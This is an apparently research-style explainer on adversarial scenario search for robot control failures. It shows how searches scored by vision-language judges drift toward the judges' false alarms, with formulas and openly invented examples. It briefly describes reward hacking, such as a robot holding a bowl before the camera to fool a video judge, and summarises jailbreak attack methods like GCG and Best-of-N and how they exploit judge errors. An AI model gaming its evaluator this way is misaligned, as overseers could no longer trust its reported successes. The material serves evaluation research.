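# When adversarial search for robot failures exploits errors in its own failure judge

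## Failure oracles and scenario search

Automated scenario search tests a robot's control software in simulation. A program varies the conditions of a task, such as object positions, lighting and camera placement. It runs the robot under each set of conditions and keeps those in which the robot fails. Engineers use the results to see where a controller is fragile and to choose new training data for it. A single search can take thousands of runs, too many for a person to watch, so software also has to decide which runs failed. When that software mistakes a success for a failure, the search can return a scene in which the robot completed its task.

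Most controllers in recent work are vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They can do very well on familiar scenes but fail after small changes. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested three such models in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*. The models succeed in 96% to 98% of trials on a standard set of ten pick-and-place tasks, but each of the paper's three main search methods found hundreds of altered scenes in which a model failed at least once in four attempts.

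### The parts of a test

The *policy* is the learned controller under test, and it stays fixed: nobody retrains it while the search runs. A *scenario* is one setting of the conditions that the search may vary. For Zhao and colleagues a scenario is a list of 25 numbers, which give the coordinates of each object on the table, the position and angle of the camera, the position of the lamp, and the colours of the background and of reflections. A *rollout* is one execution of the policy in one scenario. Two rollouts of the same scenario can end differently, since some policies draw their actions partly at random, so testers often run several and average. If θ stands for the scenario, ζ for a rollout, and s(ζ) is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the failure rate is

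$$P_{\text{fail}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,1-s(\zeta)\,]$$

and Zhao and colleagues estimate it from four rollouts per scenario.

The *failure oracle* sets the value of s. The term comes from software testing, where a test oracle is whatever decides if a program behaved correctly. An *optimizer* uses the resulting score to propose the next scenario, and the loop starts again. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) describe the same loop for cars, aircraft and robots in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*. In their notation, the simulator takes a disturbance x and produces a trajectory f(x), and a cost function measures how safe that trajectory was. The search looks for the x with the lowest cost, and any x whose cost falls below a set threshold counts as a counterexample. From here on, a *finding* is a scenario that the search returns as a failure,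 before anyone has checked it.

The constructed example used throughout is a robot arm instructed to "put the bowl on the plate". The search can move the bowl, the plate, the camera and one lamp. In one scenario, the lamp is weak and stands low on the left. The robot picks up the bowl, sets it on the plate and withdraws, but the bowl's shadow covers the far rim of the plate, so in the last frames the bowl appears to be on the bare table. A vision-language model judges from the video that the bowl missed the plate, and the search records a failure. This is a *false alarm*, because the robot made no mistake. The opposite error, a report of success when the robot failed, is a *miss*.

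### What decides that a rollout failed

A *state check* reads the simulator's own record of positions, joints and contacts. It uses no images, so the lamp cannot affect its result. *MANGO* (Valle, Ali and colleagues, 2026) gives the check for a task in which the robot must put a bowl in the bottom drawer of a cabinet and close it. The rollout passes if, at the end, the drawer is closed and the bowl is inside the drawer's region. For a simple "pick up" task, *VoxelSBFL* (2026), a method for predicting failures of vision-language-action models, requires that the robot grasp the object and lift it at least 0.02 m for five consecutive simulation frames. Such checks read the state exactly but can still give the wrong result for the task. Valle and colleagues describe rollouts that passed even though the robot dropped the object beside the cabinet door and the closing door happened to push it inside.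 Whether the check missed a failure in these rollouts depends on how much the instruction implies about how the object should get there.

A *temporal-logic formula* usually reads the same record in simulation, but over the whole rollout. Signal temporal logic, a widely used variant, builds requirements out of inequalities on measured quantities and operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". For the bowl, let d be the horizontal distance in centimetres between its centre and the plate's centre. The requirement that the bowl come within 3 cm at some moment in the first 20 seconds, and stay there for one second, is

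$$\Diamond_{[0,20]}\;\Box_{[0,1]}\;(d<3)$$

Besides true or false, the formula yields a signed number called its robustness. The lowest value of 3 − d is found for each one-second window, and the robustness is the highest of these. If the bowl gets no nearer than 1 cm to the centre and stays there, it scores 2; if it gets no nearer than 5 cm and stays there, it scores −2. An optimizer can use this number to tell a near miss from a wide one. As written, the formula would also pass a bowl that the gripper is still holding above the plate, so a tester has to notice this and add a condition. Corso and colleagues add that robustness can jump as conditions change, and that the quantity with the largest numerical range tends to dominate it.

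Two recent systems apply this approach to robot manipulation. *SPECOLA* (2026) automatically creates monitors that compute the robustness of each simulated rollout, but someone must first expose the simulator's state and map it to the quantities in the formula. *STeP* (2026) adds spatial, temporal and logical requirements to the tasks of LIBERO, a common manipulation benchmark.

A *judge* is a learned oracle, usually a vision-language model, that reads images or video. In *VISOR*, Saurabh, Valle and colleagues (2026) gave such models the instruction and the ordered frames of a rollout, and asked them to answer "Successful" or "Failure". The prompt contained no positions, contacts or worked examples. Adding examples would have raised the input from about 7,000 tokens to 64,000. Each assessment cost about three cents and took about seven seconds. The verdicts were often wrong (on one of the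 four tasks, GPT-4.1 labelled about three in four successful rollouts as failures), but the same prompt template served every task.

That reuse is the main reason testers turn to judges. People write state checks by hand, one task at a time, and a benchmark may hold dozens or hundreds of tasks. Checks written for one benchmark are also hard to reuse in another. Valle and colleagues point out that one benchmark keeps its checks in separate specification files while another embeds them in Python code. Some instructions are also hard to turn into checks. "Put the bowl on the plate" reduces to a contact and a distance, but for "tidy the table" or "set the bowl down gently", a programmer has to decide what counts. Saurabh and colleagues wanted to grade the quality of an execution as well as whether it passed, and testers had so far left judgments of quality to human viewers. Valle and colleagues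 take an intermediate approach in which language models write the state checks from the instruction and the simulator evaluates them. The verdict still depends on positions and contacts, and the approach works only where the simulator offers functions for the relevant relations and the instruction makes the goal clear.

A judge that watches the same rendered scene has a serious weakness when used for search, because the search may change the light and camera pose, which alter the judge's input even when the robot's motion is flawless.

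### How a search uses the score

*Random sampling* draws scenarios from a fixed distribution and uses the score only to record which ones failed. It is the usual baseline, and what it finds depends heavily on the distribution. Zhao and colleagues sampled close to the benchmark's default settings and got little variety, with few failures from the two stronger of their three models. When they sampled uniformly over the whole permitted range, the weakest model failed so consistently that none of its scenes had both a success and a failure in 3,200 rollouts.

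*Evolutionary search* keeps a population of scenarios, or a distribution over them, and moves it towards the high scorers. CMA-ES, a widely used version, keeps a bell-shaped distribution over the numbers that describe a scenario. Zhao and colleagues drew eight scenarios from it at a time and ran the policy four times in each. The algorithm then shifted and reshaped the distribution towards the scenarios with better scores. Four pass-or-fail verdicts can only average to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so the scores are coarse and ties are common. A judge could in principle provide a finer score, the probability it gives to "Failure". But Saurabh and colleagues found that their two models gave their chosen answer an average probability of about 0.98 or more on every task, which leaves little difference to rank scenarios by.

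In *Bayesian optimization* the program fits a statistical model, often a Gaussian process, to the scores so far. It then picks the scenario that the model marks as most promising, trading a high predicted score against uncertainty. This suits expensive or noisy rollouts. A close relative appears in the work of Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *FATE-VLA*, who train a random forest on past outcomes to predict the probability of failure. One of their two algorithms ranks candidate scenes by

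$$\alpha\,p_{\text{fail}}+(1-\alpha)\,d$$

where d is the normalized distance from scenes already tried and the weight α rises during the run to at most 0.85. They motivate the method by saying that failures are sparse and clustered. "Sparse" is relative here: one of their four models, GR00T-N1.6, succeeded in only 64.4% of a baseline's scenes to begin with. Under their method that fell to 34.7%.

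*Reinforcement learning* can train a second policy to search for failures. *RoboMD* (Sagar, Duan and colleagues, 2024) rewards this search policy when the robot's policy fails and penalizes it when the robot succeeds. In the simpler version, the search policy's actions are concrete changes, such as turning the table black and then lowering the light to 50%. In the main version, it moves through a learned space of image and text features, and the label "failure" or "success" comes from the nearest recorded rollout instead of a new run, so the search policy trains on an approximation of the true outcome.

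Zhao et al. and Kanwal et al. both scored their rollouts with their benchmarks' success criteria, so their counts do not measure how much a judge's errors would add to them. A judge can replace the success check without any other change to the search loop. The optimizer still receives one number per scenario and has no other information about what happened on the table.

### Four explanations of a finding

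Suppose the search returns the dim scenario as a failure. The policy may really have put the bowl in the wrong place, perhaps because the poor light spoiled its own camera images. The report may be a false alarm, as in the example. The scenario may be *infeasible*, meaning that no policy could have done the task, because the plate is out of the arm's reach, say, or the policy's camera shows only a wall. Or the simulator may have gone wrong, for instance by starting the bowl partly inside the plate so that the physics engine flings it away.

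Four pieces of evidence help to tell these apart. Where the task allows it, a tester can run a state check on the recorded rollout. The tester can also use *neutral re-rendering*, which means redrawing the rollout under ordinary light and from a clear camera, with the robot's motion unchanged, and judging it again. A third option is to put a different controller in the same scenario, such as a scripted one that knows every object's position. Finally, the simulator's log shows any overlapping objects or impossible speeds. The table gives the pattern to expect in a clean case.

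| Explanation | State check | Judge after neutral re-rendering | Another controller | Simulator log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real policy failure | failure | failure | can succeed | normal |
| False alarm | success | success, if light or camera caused the error | not needed | normal |
| Infeasible scenario | failure | failure | every one fails | normal |
| Simulator fault | unreliable | may show objects overlapping or jumping | unpredictable | overlaps, sudden jumps |

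In practice, the dim lamp can spoil the policy's images as well as the judge's, so the same region of the search space may contain both real failures and false alarms. The state-check column is also likely to be empty for the open-ended tasks that made a judge attractive. Success by a scripted controller that knows every position shows that the arm can do the task, but not that any policy could do it from those camera images.

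Infeasibility is the hardest of the four to establish because no number of failures can prove it, although a single success rules it out. Zhao and colleagues deal with it in two ways. If the search changes the scene so that it no longer matches the instruction, for example by moving the bowl far from the plate when the instruction mentions "the bowl next to the plate", a repair step moves the objects as little as possible to make them match again. They also give a score of zero to any scenario in which all four rollouts fail. This rule keeps the search near scenes where the policy sometimes succeeds, but it also discards severe weaknesses. A policy that fails 90% of the time in a feasible scene will fail all four rollouts about 66% of the time (0.9 to the fourth power).

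In *RedVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add a hazardous object to a scene and search for positions that make a policy behave unsafely while keeping the original task achievable. Each time the search moves the object, a validity function checks whether objects intersect or the scene collapses, and the search halves its step until the scene passes. They check that the task is feasible when they first place the object. For later moves they infer that it is still feasible, because moving a single object should leave a workable solution. That inference is reasonable for a small object, but less so for one that ends up in front of a plate the robot has to reach.

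The strongest evidence that a failure is not a simulator fault comes from testing it on a real robot. Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, searched for small changes in an object's shape that make a fixed policy fail, then tried such shapes on a real arm. Success fell from 90% on the original object to as low as 22.5%. Few testers can do this for every finding, and it doesn't rule out errors by the judge, since a video judge would see the same shadow in a real dim room.

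### The difference from reward hacking

In reward hacking, a policy learns during training to earn a high reward without doing the task. A robot in training under a video judge might learn to hold the bowl between the camera and the plate, so that the bowl looks as if it were in place. Scenario search does not train the robot. Corso and colleagues assume that the system under test and its environment stay fixed and that only the disturbances change. Here the optimizer changes the lamp, while the policy receives no reward from the judge and puts the bowl onto the plate in the same way whether or not anyone scores it.

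This loop does not require an intention to deceive. CMA-ES ranks numerical scores and has no model of the judge. Sagar and colleagues use a learned policy as the searcher, which could be said to hack its own reward, but even this policy only sets colours and light levels and never moves the robot's arm.

The two problems also exploit opposite errors. A policy that games its judge in training exploits misses, collecting reward for tasks it did not do, while a search for failures exploits false alarms. Making a judge stricter to resist a cheating policy may therefore make it reject more good rollouts, which would give a scenario search more errors to find.

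## Why maximizing a judge's failure score favours its errors

A judge can be right about 97% of randomly chosen rollouts, and most of the failures a tester finds with it can still be false. One reason is that real failures are usually rare, so even a small error rate on the many successes produces a lot of false alarms. The other is that the search moves towards scenes where the judge often reports failure, whether or not the policy failed there.

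### Precision of findings

Say that the judge *flags* a rollout when it reports a failure. To keep the arithmetic simple, take one rollout per scenario and assume that every scenario is feasible. Let π be the share of rollouts in which the policy really fails. Let t be the detection rate, the share of real failures that the judge flags, and let f be the false-alarm rate, the share of successes that it flags. Out of all rollouts, a share πt are flagged failures and a share (1 − π)f are flagged successes. The precision of findings, the share of them that are real policy failures, is therefore

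$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}$$

Suppose the policy fails in 5% of 1,000 rollouts, and the judge has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. It flags 40 of the 50 failures and 19 of the 950 successes, so 40 of the 59 flagged rollouts are real failures, a precision of 68%. If the policy improves until it fails in only 1% of rollouts, the same judge flags 8 of the 10 failures and about 20 of the 990 successes, and its precision drops to 29%.

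The formula is easier to reason about as odds:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{t}{f}$$

Only the ratio t/f matters, so halving the detection rate harms precision as much as doubling the false-alarm rate. Judges make both kinds of error in practice. GPT-4.1 flagged three in four successes as failures on one of Saurabh and colleagues' tasks. At a 5% failure rate, a judge with that false-alarm rate would have a precision below 7% even if it caught every real failure. In *When the World Is the Test Suite*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) surveyed how language models write and test programs for robots. They found that, in studies that report the direction of error, learned judges tend to err by accepting failures. One such judge passed 61 of 101 failed runs, a detection rate of about 40%.

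Language-model red teaming, the search for prompts that make a model produce harmful text, has the same problem. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) corrects an attack's reported success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision. Doing this for a robot requires estimating the judge's precision, which in practice means having people label a sample of findings.

### An example with three kinds of scene

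The formula holds for any collection of scenarios, as long as π, t and f are the rates in that collection. Testers usually measure a judge on randomly drawn scenes, but the findings come from scenes that the search chose. The following example uses invented numbers to show how much the rates can differ between the two.

The robot again has to put the bowl on the plate. Most scenes are ordinary. In a few, the lamp casts glare on the plate, which hardly affects the policy but often makes the judge report a failure. In another few, the bowl starts in an awkward position and the policy actually fails half the time. The judge detects 80% of real failures in all three groups.

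| Group | Share of scenarios | Real failures | False alarms among successes | Flag rate | Precision within the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scenes | 97% | 4% | 2% | 5.1% | 62.5% |
| Glare | 1% | 5% | 60% | 61% | 6.6% |
| Awkward placement | 2% | 50% | 2% | 41% | 97.6% |

In an example set of 100 glare scenes, the policy fails in 5, and the judge flags 4 of those. It also flags 57 of the 95 successes, so the flag rate is 61%, but only 4 of the 61 flagged scenes are real failures.

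Under random sampling, the judge's errors on glare scenes hardly show in its overall figures. Among 100,000 random scenarios, the judge flags 2,452 of the 95,070 successes as failures, a false-alarm rate of 2.6%. It also flags 3,944 real failures, so its precision is 62%. A tester might well accept those figures, even though glare scenes make up only 1% of the scenarios and produce 570 of the false alarms, nearly a quarter.

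A search that maximizes the flag rate chooses glare, where the rate is 61%, over the awkward placements, where it is 41%. Only 6.6% of its findings in glare are real failures. It would have done far better in the awkward placements, where the policy fails ten times as often and almost every finding is real. The judge ranks the two conditions in the wrong order because its false alarms in glare are more frequent than the real failures in the awkward placements.

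The average false-alarm rate does not reveal this, because each group counts towards the average only in proportion to its share of successes. If the judge flagged every success in glare, that group would still add only one percentage point to the average. If the search makes no scene more than K times as likely as it was under random sampling, false alarms as a share of all rollouts can grow at most K-fold from their starting level of about 2.5%. A search that samples twice as much glare therefore stays below 5%. A search that samples only glare has K = 100, which gives a bound of 245% and so no useful limit, since a share cannot exceed 100%.

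A modest validation set may also miss the glare scenes altogether, since a hundred randomly drawn scenes have a 37% chance of containing none. Li and colleagues describe an agent that built its own success detector and calibrated it on sixteen episodes. The detector then declared success on 699 later rollouts and was wrong about 91% of them. These errors were missed failures, and no scenario search was involved, but they show how little a small calibration set guarantees about later rollouts.

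More data does not help if the tester only looks at an average. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied Robometer, a learned model that scores robot videos for use as a training reward. They measured its AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure (0.5 is chance). On the rollouts of a policy told to open the middle drawer, the AUROC was 0.850, but it was only 0.539 when they compared successes with just the rollouts in which the robot had opened the wrong drawer. The overall AUROC is exactly the average of the AUROCs for each kind of failure, weighted by how common that kind is, and at least three quarters of the failures were of other kinds that the model scored low. The averaging problem carries over to scenario search, but the numbers don't, because the setting is policy training and the weakness concerns failures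 the model missed.

### How the mix changes as the search pushes harder

Few searches jump straight to the group with the highest score. They usually shift towards it over many rounds, and a simple model of that shift is the *exponential tilt*. Each group's new share is proportional to its old share times an exponential of its score:

$$w_g'=\frac{w_g\,e^{s_g/\beta}}{\sum_h w_h\,e^{s_h/\beta}}$$

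Here w is a group's share of the scenarios, s is its score, and β is a positive number that sets how strongly the search prefers high scores. At 1/β = 0, the shares stay the same. As 1/β grows, the group with the highest score comes to make up nearly all of the scenarios.

In the example, we use the flag rate as the score. At 1/β = 5, the exponential is 1.29 for ordinary scenes, 21.1 for glare and 7.8 for awkward placements. Multiplying these by the old shares and rescaling the results to add up to one gives new shares of 77%, 13% and 10%. The table shows the search from random sampling to its limit.

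| | 1/β = 0 | 1/β = 5 | 1/β = 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ordinary scenes | 97% | 77% | 22% | 0% |
| Share of glare | 1% | 13% | 61% | 100% |
| Share of awkward placements | 2% | 10% | 17% | 0% |
| Real findings per 1,000 rollouts | 39 | 68 | 98 | 40 |
| False alarms per 1,000 rollouts | 25 | 90 | 355 | 570 |
| False-alarm rate among successes | 2.6% | 9.9% | 40% | 60% |
| Precision of findings | 62% | 43% | 22% | 6.6% |

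Precision falls throughout, but the number of real failures found rises at first, from 39 to 98 per 1,000 rollouts at 1/β = 10. False alarms rise from 25 to 355 over the same range. A tester who counts only confirmed failures could therefore think for quite a while that the search is getting better, and in a sense it is, if findings are easy to check.

The awkward placements' share rises and then falls because the tilt increases a group's share when its score is above the current average and decreases it when its score is below. Random sampling starts with an average flag rate of 6.4%, so glare and awkward placements both grow at the expense of ordinary scenes. By 1/β = 10 the average has reached 45%, above the awkward placements' 41%, and their share has begun to shrink. Luo and colleagues derive the same two stages for policy training. Under weak optimization, an outcome becomes more common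 if its mean score is above the average, while under strong optimization its share depends on how much of the very top of the score range it occupies.

In *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)*, Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026) use the tilt to search for failures of vehicles and other controlled systems (their β corresponds to 1/β here). They prove that, among all distributions that reach a given average score, the tilted one stays closest to the original as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. A search that raises the average score while otherwise changing the distribution as little as possible therefore produces a tilt. An algorithm such as CMA-ES will not follow the formula exactly, so the table shows a tendency and cannot predict the precision of a particular search. Luo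 and colleagues checked the tilt's predictions against trained robot policies, which is a related setting. For searches over robot programs, Li and colleagues write that nobody has yet measured the effect systematically.

All the results in the table depend on the assumption that the search favours *regions* with a high flag rate. If it instead gave every flagged rollout the same weight, regardless of region, the tilt would multiply real failures and false alarms by the same factor, and precision would stay at 62% however strong the tilt was.

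Some methods work roughly like this. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) applies a tilt that penalizes safe scenarios but is constant past the failure threshold. In the limit, it samples from the original distribution restricted to failures. *RADIUM* (2024), a method for predicting and repairing robot failures, also takes into account a scenario's original probability, and its weight levels off for scenarios far beyond the threshold. If a judge replaced their safety measures, such methods would find false alarms in roughly the same proportion as random sampling does.

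Many other searches, including CMA-ES and the random forest of Kanwal and colleagues, compare regions because they have to predict where the next failure will be. If the forest were trained on a judge's verdicts, it would learn each region's flag rate and rank glare above the awkward placements.

### Random noise and repeatable errors

The discussion so far has treated the judge's false alarms in glare as fixed. But a vision-language model picks its words partly at random, so its verdict on the same video can change from one call to the next. Searches exploit this random error too, though in a different way, and it needs a different remedy.

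Take one recorded rollout. Let y be the correct verdict, 1 for failure and 0 for success. The judge's score on its i-th reading of the video is

$$s_i=y+b+\varepsilon_i$$

where b is the *repeatable error*, the same on every reading, and ε is *noise* that averages out to zero. If ε is independent between readings and has variance σ², the average of k readings still contains all of b, but the variance of its noise is only σ²/k.

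Noise alone is enough to make a search overrate its best find. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed this for business decisions in which an analyst estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the chosen option's estimate is too high on average, because an option is more likely to be chosen when its value is overestimated. If three options are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by an average of 0.85 standard deviations. The excess rises to 1.03 standard deviations with four options and 1.54 with ten. It would be about 3.2 for a search that scores 1,000 equally hard scenarios and keeps the one with the highest score.

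The proof is short, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets it out. Let i be the option with the highest estimate and j the option that is truly best, and write v for true values and v̂ for estimates. The estimate of i is at least as high as that of j, and the true value of i is at most that of j. Hence

$$\hat v_i-v_i\;\ge\;\hat v_j-v_j$$

The right-hand side is zero on average because the estimate of j is unbiased and j does not depend on the estimates. So the left-hand side, the overestimate of the chosen option, can't be negative on average.

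The curse weakens when the options' true values differ. For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the published paper gave an average overestimate of 0.22, but Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected this to 0.54 after finding an error in their simulation. The overestimate falls to 0.21 at two standard deviations and 0.07 at three. The curse also weakens when errors are positively correlated. If a judge is equally harsh on every scene, all the scores rise together and the ranking does not change. In the glare example, the judge is harsh in only one region, so the ranking changes.

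Scoring the selected scenario a second time removes the inflation caused by selection, as long as the tester discards the original score. The new score played no part in the selection, so its noise is zero on average. But this assumes the judge's scores are unbiased. A judge that mistakes a shadow for a gap between bowl and plate is biased on that scene, so it is likely to repeat the error in the second score.

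Suppose two invented judges each flag 50 of 1,000 successful rollouts. The first errs purely at random, with a 5% chance of flagging any success on each reading. If the tester submits the 50 flagged videos again, this judge flags two or three of them, and a third reading will usually clear those as well. The second judge makes a repeatable error. All 50 of its flagged videos contain the misleading shadow, and it flags all 50 again on the second and third readings. Requiring repeated flags also discards real failures when a judge misses them at random. With a detection rate of 80% per reading, only 64% of real failures get flagged twice in two readings.

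If the judge has a 60% false-alarm rate in glare, it may flag the same six in ten videos every time, flag each video on six readings out of ten, or do a mixture of the two. Even in the second case, a majority vote over many readings ends in a false alarm, because the share of readings that flag the video settles at 0.6. More readings give the tester a more precise estimate of the judge's average verdict on the video, but they don't correct that average if it is wrong.

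The little evidence available suggests that repeatable errors matter more than random ones for video judges. Saurabh and colleagues measured probabilities of about 0.98 or more, and if repeated calls draw from these, two readings of the same video should disagree in at most about 4% of cases. Noise that small can't explain why GPT-4.1 rejected most successes on one task.

The wording of the prompt is a less obvious source of repeatable error. Li and colleagues report a test in which GPT-5.1 scored 613 real-robot recordings under several wordings of the same instruction. For 15.3% of the recordings, its verdict changed between failure and success depending on the wording. A search normally keeps the prompt fixed, so an error caused by the wording recurs on every call. Repeated calls therefore won't expose the error, though rewording the prompt may.

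Running the policy again in the same scenario averages over the policy's own randomness, but the lamp stays where it was. If the shadow covers the rim of the plate in the first video, it will probably cover it in the next three. Zhao and colleagues' four rollouts per scenario would therefore do little to reduce this kind of error if a judge scored them.

Repeating rollouts can add false alarms if the search stops at the first flag. If the policy never fails in some scenario and the judge randomly raises a false alarm on 2% of rollouts, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 rollouts is 87%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* calls the same effect in language-model red teaming "implicit judge hacking". An attack that samples many replies collects the judge's errors even though it isn't designed to exploit them.

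### When the argument fails

The drop in precision needs false alarms that cluster in some part of the search space. If they are spread evenly, f is the same everywhere, and the flag rate in a region with failure rate π is

$$\pi t+(1-\pi)f=f+\pi\,(t-f)$$

If the judge's error rates are the same in all conditions and it flags failures more often than successes, its flag rate rises with the failure rate π. Searching for the highest flag rate then finds the highest failure rate and improves precision. If the false-alarm rate in glare were 2%, as it is everywhere else, the flag rate in glare would drop from 61% to 5.9%. The search would then converge on the awkward placements, and 97.6% of its findings would be real failures. A judge with a higher average false-alarm rate can therefore be better for a search if its errors show no pattern that the search could follow.

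Clustered false alarms also do little harm if the real failures score higher. In the example, the awkward placements would score higher than glare if the policy failed in more than about 76% of them instead of 50%. Whether the search ends up on the judge's errors therefore depends on the policy as much as on the judge. A weak policy has regions where it nearly always fails, and these outscore the false alarms. Retraining removes such regions first, so a search that worked well on an early version of a policy may return mostly false alarms on a later one, even with the same judge and settings.

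Khandait and colleagues state this condition more precisely. If every failure scores higher than every non-failure, a strong enough tilt drives the share of failures among the sampled scenarios towards 100%. If failures only tend to score higher, the tilt still raises their share, but possibly by very little. The invented example satisfies this weaker condition. Its true failure rate rises from 4.9% under random sampling to 12% at 1/β = 10, then falls to 5% as glare scenarios come to dominate the sample, leaving a gain of only a tenth of a percentage point. The stronger condition cannot hold for individual pass-or-fail verdicts if any are false alarms, because a false alarm and a detected failure both score 1. Separating them requires a finer score, and a judge that is nearly always certain hardly provides one.

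Finally, the search may vary only things that do not directly affect the judge's view. If the judge has its own fixed camera and steady light, and the search changes the weight of the bowl or the friction of the table, no setting can produce glare. The same is true of disturbances that the tester adds only to the images the policy receives. This protection is incomplete, because anything that changes the robot's motion also changes the video. A heavier bowl may leave the arm resting in front of the plate at the end of a successful rollout, and the judge may then report that the bowl is missing. Object positions are an intermediate case. Moving the bowl changes how hard the task is for the policy, but it also changes how large the bowl appears to the judge and what stands in front of it.

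## Experiments on optimization against imperfect judges

So far, the argument that a search drifts towards its judge's errors has rested on a simple model and invented numbers. A literature search found no study of robot scenario search that reports what share of its findings were false alarms, so nobody seems to have tested the prediction directly. The closest measurements come from two related fields. In language-model red teaming, an attack searches for prompts while the model under attack stays fixed. In robot training, a policy learns from a video model's scores, which researchers can compare with what the robot actually did.

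### Oracles in robot red teaming

Robot red teaming offers little evidence about judges because its searches mostly rely on simulator state. Zhang and colleagues add a hazardous object to a scene and detect unsafe behaviour with yes-or-no tests on the simulator's state and the robot's actions. A violation can be a single event, an event that happens more often than a set limit, or one event that follows another. The search moves the object until the test detects the target violation. Within ten rounds, it produced that violation in 64.9% to 95.5% of episodes, depending on the policy.

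Glare cannot inflate those rates, though a badly written test could. The paper's nearest equivalent to an audit is a breakdown of the unsafe rollouts. In most of them, the robot had interacted with at least one object involved in its task, so the policy had not simply stopped working. The breakdown does not show whether a person would have called each violation unsafe.

Goel and colleagues score each deformed object by the policy's success in simulator rollouts. Their vision-language model only picks which points on the object's surface to move and does not judge failure. Zhao and colleagues use their benchmarks' success criteria, as do Kanwal and colleagues. False findings may well be rare in all this work, but that is no evidence of how common they are when a search relies on a video judge.

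### Attacks on language models

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, compares automated judges' labels with human labels on the output of real attacks. The researchers drew 100 harmful requests at random from the 400 in HarmBench, a standard test set, and tried them on four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used five attacks that depend on a judge to different degrees.

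| Attack | How it works | Role of the judge during the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | sends the request unchanged and samples replies | none |
| GCG | swaps tokens in a suffix to make a compliant reply more likely | none |
| PAIR | a second language model rewrites the prompt over several rounds | unclear |
| Best-of-N | sends up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of the request | picks the reply most likely to be harmful |
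| GCG-REINFORCE | works like GCG, but favours suffixes whose replies the judge calls harmful | guides the search |

The researchers group PAIR with the attacks that ignore the judge, although they also say it refines its prompts using a judge's feedback. They also strengthened direct prompting by sampling. Both choices make the comparison between attacks that use a judge and attacks that don't less clear-cut.

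People then rated 6,642 replies from 1 (a plain refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 or more as harmful. The ratings measure compliance rather than danger, so a compliant reply counts as harmful even if its instructions would never work. The researchers labelled 2,370 replies themselves and hired labellers for the rest. When they reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments, they agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-harmless decisions.

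Most attack attempts fail, and paying people to read thousands of refusals would have used up the budget. The researchers therefore had people label only the replies that a separate judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, which correspond to findings in a robot search.

The paper reports that 1,437 of the labelled replies were harmful and 5,205 were harmless, but it swaps the percentages, giving 78% for harmful and 22% for harmless. The counts are probably right, because the paper also reports that the number of replies falls as the rating rises from 1 to 5. If so, only about 22% of the flagged replies were harmful. The sample mixes attacks and models that contributed different numbers of replies, so this figure doesn't estimate StrongREJECT's precision under any particular attack.

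#### Accuracy near chance

To test four other published judges, the researchers balanced the data so that half the replies for each attack and model were harmful. That left 2,746 replies, on which guessing would score 50%. When the attack was direct prompting, the HarmBench judge scored as low as 45% on replies from Llama-3.1-8B and reached 58% on replies from the largest Gemma model. The paper's text gives the average over all judges as 57%, but a figure caption gives it as 53%.

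A different threshold would not have helped much. JailJudge, another of the four, gives a graded score, and its AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B's replies ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack. At 0.48, a harmless reply scores higher than a harmful one slightly more often than not.

These figures look so poor partly because the researchers chose the sample from one judge's findings, which makes any judge with similar weaknesses look much worse. Suppose that two judges each flag 50 of 1,000 harmless replies, and that 30 of those replies are flagged by both. The second judge is right about 95% of the harmless replies overall, but it is right about only 20 of the 50 that the first judge flagged, or 40%.

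Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, used a more ordinary sample of 596 labelled replies from HarmBench's validation set, on which a dedicated safety classifier detected 97.4% of the harmful replies with a precision of 83.5%. The two results are compatible because Gao tested the judge on a general mixture of replies, while *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested judges on replies that another judge had already flagged. That harder sample is more relevant to a robot tester who wants a second judge to review the first one's findings. However, nobody labelled the replies that StrongREJECT passed in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, so the study cannot show how much real harm StrongREJECT missed.

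Another limit of the study is that the HarmBench judge is built on Llama 2, a model from 2023. A current frontier model might judge these replies considerably better, but the study did not test one. The researchers also left out proprietary models as targets, partly because providers often suspended accounts that submitted harmful requests.

#### The effect of sampling and feedback

Best-of-N shows most clearly how a judge's errors can change a result. On Gemma-3-1B, it had the highest reported success rate of the attacks in the paper's main comparison, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision on that attack.

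The correction is rough because the usual rule counts a request as a success for the attacker if the judge flags any reply to it, and an attack that makes thousands of attempts may collect many flagged replies. At 22% precision, one flagged reply has a 22% chance of being harmful. If the judge's errors were independent, the chance that at least one of ten flagged replies is harmful would be 92%. The researchers therefore advise collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first. This advice is less useful for a dim robot scene, where the same shadow may cause the same error in all ten flagged rollouts.

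GCG and GCG-REINFORCE offer a closer comparison, since they differ mainly in whether the judge guides the search. On Llama-3.1-8B, JailJudge's AUROC was 0.64 for GCG and 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE, which uses the judge's feedback. We would expect such a drop if feedback leads an attack towards a judge's errors. But this result covers one judge on one model, and direct prompting, which uses no feedback, was among the hardest attacks to judge on that model. The study therefore provides good evidence that heavy sampling collects false alarms, but only weak evidence that feedback adds to them.

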